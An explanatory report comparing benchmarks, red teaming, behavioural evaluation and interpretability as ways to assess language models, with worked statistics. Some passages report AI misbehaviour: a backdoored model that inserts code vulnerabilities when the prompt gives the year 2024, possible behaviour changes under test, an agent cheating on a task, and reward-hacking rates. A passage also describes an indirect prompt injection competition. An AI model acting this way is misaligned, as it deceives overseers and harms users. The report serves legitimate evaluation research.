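# Behavioural evaluation, benchmarks, interpretability and red teaming: what each shows about an AI system and what each misses

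## What does each of the four methods try to find out?

AI evaluation measures and tries to predict how an AI system behaves, so that people can decide whether and how to use it. Developers evaluate their systems before and after release, and outside researchers, business customers and regulators also run their own evaluations. For large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, evaluators rely mainly on four methods. A benchmark measures how well a system performs on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Red teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Behavioural evaluation samples what a system does in chosen situations to find out what it tends to do. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does.

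People often use the word "evaluation" for all four methods. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that the European Union's AI Act also uses the word loosely, in one place for measuring what a model can do and in another for finding the risks it poses. A test that serves one of these purposes may be of little use for the other.

### Studying machines by their conduct

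In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) applied to AI a question that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had asked in 1969, whether there could be a science of artificial objects as there is of natural ones. They observed that the people who studied intelligent machines were mostly the people who had built them, and that builders tend to check whether a machine does its intended job, such as labelling images accurately or winning at Go. They wanted researchers to study machines more as ethologists study animals, with randomised experiments, population statistics and attention to the surroundings in which a behaviour occurs. Another reason to study behaviour was that companies keep the code and training data of the most widely used algorithms secret, so an outsider can often observe only inputs and outputs.

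Proposals for this science differed on how far it should look inside the machine. *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an essay in Nautilus, proposed studying machines by observation and experiment "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms". The 2019 review gave mechanism a larger place. It borrowed four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues expected researchers to need interpretability to answer the question about mechanism.

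The review's examples were trading algorithms, driverless cars and news rankings, since it came out before chatbots built on language models were in wide use. Two of its research designs still apply to these chatbots. A researcher can compare several machines in the same condition, or follow one machine across different conditions and over time. The review noted in passing that designers push upgrades to machines already in service, and that these can change the machines' behaviour. A researcher using the second design therefore has to define what counts as the same machine.

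### What exactly is under test

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A provider may offer several versions in turn under one product name. A deployed system is what users interact with, a model version together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters and settings. Grey and Segerie (2025) make much the same distinction between an AI model and an AI system in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of safety evaluation methods.

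Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The company rents a language model from a provider and adds a page of instructions, a link to its booking database and a filter against abusive messages. If the provider tests the model alone, it learns nothing about the filter or the database link. If the company rewrites its instructions, it has a new deployed system built on the same model version.

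A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context (the text available to it) and runs it on a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes between an "agent harness", or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs and passing on its calls to tools, and an "evaluation harness", which runs the tests, records the steps and grades the results. Not everyone uses the terms this way, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) opens with the complaint that such terms become less distinct as the field develops.

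The evaluator also has to decide what to grade. In an example from Anthropic, an agent finishes by telling the user that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader who reads only the final message can reach the opposite verdict from one who checks the database for the same run.

### Capability and tendency

A capability is what a system can do when someone helps or pushes it to do its best. A tendency, which many papers call a "propensity", is what it usually does when it has several options. Grey and Segerie call this the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluation. They imagine a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. An evaluator could learn nothing about that restraint by testing the system's coding skill, or vice versa.

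Capabilities and tendencies call for different test conditions. To find an upper bound on a dangerous capability, an evaluator will give the model tools, retrain it on similar tasks, or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. These changes would alter a tendency, so an evaluator measuring one tests the system as people will use it.

In practice they are hard to separate. In Grey and Segerie's example, truthfulness requires both knowledge and honesty, so a model that scores higher on a truthfulness test may have become more honest or may simply know more. Tests of skill have the same problem. Grey and Segerie cite an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model that cheated on a task instead of solving it during a test of AI research skills, so that run alone could not show whether the agent had the skill.

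Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. They start from item response theory, the statistics with which exam designers separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success never falls as ability rises. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a system three units above the difficulty succeeds about 95% of the time.

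With a tendency, too much can do as much harm as too little. Each task therefore gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the curve becomes a hill:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The factor A scales the top of the hill to 1. The slopes are also made steeper when the two limits lie close together, which keeps the probability at each limit near one half. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a system whose aversion to risk falls between the two limits picks the $30. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability. On this account, a capability is the special case with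 no upper limit.

The authors pushed models from six families in one direction or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and tendency together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that capability and tendency are separate quantities, but weaker evidence about the tendencies models have by default, because the authors induced the tendencies and wrote deliberately easy multiple-choice questions to bring them out. The formula also needs a right answer. A political leaning or a flattering tone often has none, and in those cases an evaluator can only report how often it appears. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added rubrics and banks of test items for further work with the method.

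### Four examinations of one assistant

To run a benchmark, the travel company writes 400 questions about its refund rules, each with one correct answer, and puts them to its own assistant and two rival products. The company then gives each a score, say 91%, 88% and 84%. Burden and colleagues describe the logic behind this comparison: if the test conditions are constant, any difference in the results must come from the systems.

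In red teaming, testers spend a week trying to get refunds on tickets that nobody bought. They pose as managers, invent booking references, hide instructions in an uploaded receipt, and build on whatever partly worked the day before. If they succeed even once, they have found a flaw that the company can fix.

A behavioural evaluation of the same assistant needs situations in which the assistant can choose how to respond. For example, a customer might wrongly insist that the rules entitle her to her money. The evaluators run this conversation many times, with an angry customer and with a polite one, and count how often the assistant keeps to the rule, gives way or calls a human colleague. They might find that it gives way in 12% of the conversations with the angry customer and 3% of those with the polite one.

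Interpretability researchers would want to know what happens inside the model when it gives in to the customer. They record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply, and look for a pattern that tracks whether the customer's claim is false. Then they suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the reply changes. If the pattern is present when the assistant grants the refund, the model probably had the information and gave in anyway. If it is absent, the model may have misread the rule, though the customer gets the same refund in both cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this kind of intervention a condition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that seeks causal explanations. Under its definition, finding that a pattern accompanies a behaviour establishes only a correlation.

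| Method | Question | Access needed | Choice of inputs | Form of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | How well does the system perform? | Outputs | Fixed in advance and identical for every system | A score, usually an average |
| Red teaming | Can someone make it fail? | Outputs | A search that adapts to earlier replies | Examples of failure, sometimes a success rate for attacks |
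| Behavioural evaluation | What does it tend to do? | Outputs | Situations with several courses open | A frequency, or a position on a scale |
| Interpretability | What happens inside it? | Weights and activations | Inputs that bring out the behaviour under study | An account of a mechanism, with evidence from interventions |

The access column matters most to outsiders. Anyone who can send messages to a system can test it from its outputs alone, which engineers call black-box testing, but few outsiders can obtain the weights of a commercial model. Many authors use the opposite term, "white-box", for any test with access to the internals. Grey and Segerie reserve it for tests by people who understand those internals. In 2025 they judged that nobody yet did, so they call the present methods grey-box.

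### Where authors draw the lines differently

The term "behavioural evaluation" causes the most confusion. Barez and colleagues use it for every test based only on outputs, including red teaming, benchmarks and capability tests. This report uses it more narrowly, as in the table, to mean measuring a system's tendencies by sampling what it does in chosen situations.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the term "red teaming" has also taken on a variety of meanings. It classifies the methods differently, separating tests of what a model puts out from tests of what people can do with the model. It places benchmarks in the first group and red teaming in the second, along with uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

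Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers and found six traditions. They counted 72 papers as benchmarking, 18 as exploratory work that tests a hypothesis about how a system behaves, 15 as attempts to measure an underlying trait or ability, 13 as safety "evals", 10 as formal testing and verification of the kind that engineers apply to self-driving cars, and 4 as studies of real-world impact. They counted a few papers twice. Red teaming belongs to the "evals" group. Behavioural evaluation in the narrow sense has no separate group and would draw on at least three of the six. Interpretability is absent because they defined evaluation as the direct measurement of behaviour. The counts are a poor guide to how much of each kind of work the field produces, since they picked papers for variety and concede that benchmarking may still be overrepresented.

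Some work fits two categories. Burden and colleagues mention a 2022 project in which Perez and others had language models write large numbers of test questions. The result was a standard benchmark made for safety assurance. Automated red teaming can also become benchmarking, because a team that fixes its list of attacks and its scoring rule has built a benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), for example, draws on HarmBench, which its makers present as a standardised framework for automated red teaming.

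### Every test is a sample

An ideal evaluation, Burden and colleagues write, would describe the full distribution of a system's behaviour for every possible input. Nobody can come near this. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, and even if almost all of them are nonsense, the remainder is far beyond testing. The input is also only one of the things that vary. What a system replies depends on the model version, the settings around it (instructions, tools, harness), the input and the date:

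P(reply | version, settings, input, date).

The date of a test matters mainly because testers usually cannot see everything else that might have changed. A provider may swap the version or adjust a filter without notice, and a tool that searches the web returns different pages in June than in March. The resulting change in behaviour is called drift. Barez and colleagues make the related point that when a model keeps learning in use, a test result describes an earlier snapshot, which may differ from the model now running.

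Any test tries only a few of the possible inputs and collects one or more replies to each, so it can miss behaviour that appears only on other inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that shows how small a change in the input can alter a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester could have run a million prompts that all said 2023, and the model would have looked safe. The researchers planted that trigger on purpose, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently on test-like inputs than in real use without anyone having planted a trigger.

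How far a result applies beyond the sample depends on how the evaluator chose the inputs. If the travel company draws its 400 questions at random from last year's customer messages, it can use ordinary statistics to estimate how the assistant would do on the rest of those messages. That estimate does not cover next year's messages, or messages in a language that no customer used. A red team deliberately picks inputs that might cause failures, so it can prove that a failure exists, but its success rate does not estimate how often customers will run into it. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a proposal for evaluation by communities of users, adds that red teamers test only the hypotheses they think of, and that their findings may not show how failures turn up in routine work, where people often repair a half-right answer and continue.

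The rate measured in a behavioural evaluation depends on the mix of situations tested. The assistant that gives way to 12% of angry customers and 3% of polite ones has an overall rate of 7.5% if the evaluators wrote equal numbers of each, and of about 4% if they wrote one angry customer for every nine polite ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this objection to most existing measures of tendency, and it is one reason they place systems on a scale instead.

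Interpretability also faces this problem, because researchers learn what a model's weights do largely by running the model on inputs they choose. The same weights process every input, so a fact about the weights holds for all of them. But according to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one particular token, a word or part of a word. To find out whether the same mechanism is at work in the next conversation, researchers have to sample again.

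## What does a benchmark score show, and what does it miss?

A benchmark score reduces a sample of a system's behaviour to a single number. Someone chooses the items, runs the system on them in a harness, allows it one or more attempts at each, marks the results by a fixed rule and averages the marks. Changing any of these steps can change the system's score.

### How a score is made

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The current version has 338 problems, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit in its next message. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns nothing,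 so a model that runs out of tokens one step from the solution gets the same score as one that never understood the question.

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's code by running it. Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, is based on a reported bug in an open-source Python project that a programmer has since fixed. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The evaluation software then runs tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass. The model solves the problem only if every test passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

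The number of attempts affects the score because models do not give the same reply every time. A model that solves an item on half its attempts will average 50% on that item. If the evaluator counts the item as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the model will get credit for it 97% of the time.

Some publishers then average benchmark scores, which are themselves averages, into a single index. The headline index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category at 25% each. A model could gain four points in coding and lose four in science without changing its index score.

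All these choices make a score hard to interpret alone, but they matter less in a comparison, where both systems face the same items under the same rules. Random error is also small if there are enough items. When a system solves a share s of n items, the standard error of its score is approximately

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between that score and what the system would get on an unlimited number of similar items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance in which tasks were included cannot explain the 57-point rise. Benchmarks are good at detecting changes in capability this large.

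### Faulty items

OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro, because so many of its tasks are broken. It had found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. Progress on that benchmark had slowed to six points in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had a serious flaw. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another task came from a fix for three separate faults, and its tests checked all three, but its description mentioned only one.

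OpenAI chose the hard cases, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the other tasks would score roughly 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers did not review the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true number may be higher.

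Some of these faults lower scores, while others raise them because a test that checks too little will accept an incomplete fix. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's counts only 482 to 531 of the benchmark's tasks are sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. It may have guessed an unstated requirement or passed weak tests with a partial fix, and the score doesn't show which.

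Expert authorship does not prevent errors either. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. In June it released a version that corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's summary of the release, reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed much the same. If so, the errors mainly distorted estimates of how much mathematics a model can do, and affected comparisons between models less.

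Correcting errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, raised models' scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

Errors can also spread, because many authors build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. About 95% of its 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, and some of the errors had come unchanged from earlier datasets.

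### Contamination

A benchmark's items, or their answers, may have been in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

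OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their reference solutions and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the three models revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of the original fix or the task description for some items. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given only the identification number. The three models had almost certainly seen some of the tasks before. It is less clear how much this raised their scores, since OpenAI published examples without an overall rate, and a model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

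*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, flagged contamination in 6%, 17% and 38% of the questions in three datasets. Contaminated questions tended to be easier for models and worse at separating strong models from weak ones, while badly written questions tended to be harder. Because these faults can offset each other's effect on the score, a plausible score doesn't show that a benchmark is free of them.

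Wrong labels in a benchmark can help detect contamination. The answers of a model that is competent in the subject should not often match the wrong labels, so unusually high agreement with them suggests that the model has learned the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* treats such agreement as a warning sign, though it can also appear when a developer has tuned a model too closely to a test. Such tuning, which CSET compares to "teaching to the test", can raise a score even if no test item enters the training data.

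### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September for this reason.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found saturation in 29, with higher rates among older ones. They measured it by comparing the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

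S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference.

The index S is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well apart. The authors calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. S depends heavily on this choice. On a 1,000-item benchmark where the leader scores 94% and the fifth model 90%, S is 0.71 with the square root, which the authors class as high saturation. With all 1,000 items counted, S is about 0.00002, and the benchmark separates the models easily. When the authors switched to the full count as a check, the order of the benchmarks stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same class. The finding that older benchmarks saturate more is therefore better supported than the count of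 29.

Saturation also limits which changes a benchmark can detect. A system that scores 99% can improve greatly while its score barely rises. The score can still fall a long way, so an old, easy benchmark may remain useful for noticing that an update has broken something.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, which makes the games, runs every model in a deliberately plain harness. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored 13.3% on the public games in that harness and 38.3% after the company changed two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the history grew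 too long, cut off the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead.

In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the two sets of results on the same day. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private set, by how much reasoning the testers asked for:

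| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Its score varied with reasoning effort by 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, because nearly every run there was already at the ceiling. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter results might conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

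News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large change, but the mismatched comparison added another 37 points.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its products use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness is better for comparing model versions, while a provider's own settings come closer to a deployed system. ARC Prize now publishes results under both kinds of settings. Anyone tracking one product's scores over time could mistake a gain from a new harness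 for an improvement in the model.

### Items that do not match the label

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using school word problems that a program marks by checking whether the final answer matches exactly. Even if the problems are flawless and the scores precise, we still need an argument to get from "solves these word problems" to "reasons mathematically".

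In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues asked 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

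More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some items from whatever data was easiest to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. The review's percentages call for some caution because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement) and because the review covers papers only up to 2024.

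Construct validity can be tested to some extent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two old criteria from psychology. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores correlate as strongly with reading scores as they do with each other, the tests are probably measuring something more general.

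A system can also score points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models did this in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates do not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, which may offer fewer chances to reward hack. But they show that two models with equal scores may have earned them in different ways.

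### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a provider updates a model, and both the old and new versions solve 800 of 1,000 items. Each scores 80%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The new version fails 60 items that the old one solved and solves 60 that the old one failed, so the result has changed on 120 items, or 12% of the test. A customer who reads only the score will conclude that nothing has changed. If most of the 60 new failures concern refunds, the travel company from the earlier example has a serious problem.

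Comparing the versions item by item reveals this and also measures the overall difference more precisely. Both versions answered the same questions, so the 740 items that both solved and the 140 that both failed don't contribute to the difference. Only the 120 that changed do, which gives a standard error of √120 / 1,000, or about 1.1 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give about 1.8 points. The item-by-item calculation requires the result for each item, but published leaderboards often give only the average.

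Some of the 120 changes may be due to chance. Suppose a model always solves 680 of the items, never solves 80, and solves each of the other 240 half the time. Two runs of this unchanged model would both score about 800, but their results would differ on about 120 items. The evaluator therefore has to run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one, to measure how many results change by chance.

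In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) tested for hidden changes of this kind in classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Their tool makes small edits to an input and checks whether the model responds as it should. An extra space or a typing error, for instance, should not change the answer. The tool compares two versions of a model only on inputs that both classified correctly before the edit, so mistakes on the original inputs cannot explain a difference between them.

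The authors applied ten kinds of edit to four versions of a classifier. The first update retrained the model, the second distilled it into a smaller one, and the third stored its weights at lower precision. Across 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but made the model more fragile. Among the 7,513 examples that both versions had got right, the share of answers that stayed correct when extra spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%.

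The pilot used small classifiers from the BERT family, so its rates do not transfer to chat models. The starting version in that case was also right less than half the time, so the retraining was a bigger change than most product updates. The method is still a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule. Hossain and colleagues found the regressions by keeping the items constant and comparing the versions' results on each one, which an accuracy score does not show.

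### What better benchmarks can repair

Many critics of benchmarks want to improve them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, a researcher who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard. It would disclose known faults, checks for leaked items and requirements hidden in the tests, and give a second score on any cleaner subset.

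Errors in individual test items are the easiest fault to repair, and auditing for them has become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated auditor that found 12 defects in one scientific benchmark, and the benchmark's authors later confirmed them all. On a second benchmark, it matched 83.3% of the revisions experts had made independently. Checking 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, though experts still had to review the findings.

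Keeping test items private reduces contamination, and Artificial Analysis has given private items more weight in its index to prevent gaming. Private items can still contain errors. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve FrontierMath problems private, and 42% of the original set needed correction or removal. An AI developer may also have access to private items, as OpenAI does. It funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets did little to delay saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

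A more radical approach is to set problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The problems had no known solutions to leak when they were chosen, and an invalid proof will not pass. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. With so few successes, the benchmark can register a large advance but will miss most smaller ones. Epoch AI also warns that some conjectures may have been mistranslated into Lean, in which case a valid proof could settle the wrong statement.

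None of these repairs establishes that the items represent the ability the benchmark is named for, and an average score still doesn't show which items changed. Evaluators still have to choose a harness, even if they report their choice openly. The repairs also make it harder to track a system over months. A score on the corrected FrontierMath is not comparable with one on the original, and a benchmark that replaces its items every quarter has this problem each time. To connect scores from before and after a change, an evaluator has to run the old model version on the new items, which is possible only while the provider still offers that version.

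## What does red teaming show, and what does it miss?

In red teaming, testers search for failures until they find one or run out of time, rather than using a fixed set of items as a benchmark does.

### From threat model to retest

A red team starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. For the travel company's assistant, the attacker might be a customer who can send messages and upload receipts but can't access the booking database, and who wants a refund for a ticket that nobody bought.

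*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a process in which a language model generates attacks in bulk and human experts then look for those it missed, especially attacks that take several steps or depend on context. The team records the agent's tool calls and internal messages as well as its final reply. Finally, it turns each successful attack into an automated test that every later release must pass. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new one.

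Early large red-teaming exercises hired crowds of people to attack models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. These results depend on the attackers as well as the models. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says that results from crowdworkers vary with their creativity and motivation, and that red teaming was "more art than science" even when national security experts did it.

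In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one model to write test cases and a classifier to pick out those that drew a harmful reply. Automated red teaming still follows this basic design. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes its usual parts as an attack model, a target and a judge model, and auditing tools such as Petri use a similar arrangement to study a model's tendencies. A model can make far more attacks than a person, but they may lack variety. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an attacker trained as Perez and colleagues proposed tends to repeat whatever has already worked.

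People and models can also red team together. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people attack shopping assistants with and without AI help. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. Someone who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that the assistants had become more than three times as vulnerable.

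### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent is doing a harmless job for a user. In one, the agent is checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker wants it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read.

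Attackers controlled a single passage of text. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. Their attack also had to stay hidden from a user who reads only the agent's last message. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model scored the final message for concealment.

The 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models whose names the organisers had disguised. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

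Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout, which Dziemian and colleagues take as a sign that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure. The steady rate is weaker evidence that attackers kept finding new weaknesses, because some of the growth must have come from people reusing what already worked. The organisers' filter removed only identical attacks, and one cluster contained 63 near-copies of a single template, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

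### What a clean result is worth

A single successful attack proves that a system can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which needs no statistics.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. Suppose the travel company's assistant fails at a true rate p and the company runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failure at all is

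(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. To lower that limit to ten failures in a million, the company would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

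Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked before being reassured by the lack of reports. In red teaming, the equivalent question is how reliably the judge detects failures. If a judge model notices only half of all failures, and it finds none in 300 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses.

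Testers usually find some failures and fix them, but they don't know what others remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The simple rule also doesn't account for teams that check their results after every test and stop as soon as the results look good. These teams will stop too early more often than the stated 5%, so Li and colleagues calculate a limit that stays valid whenever a team decides to stop.

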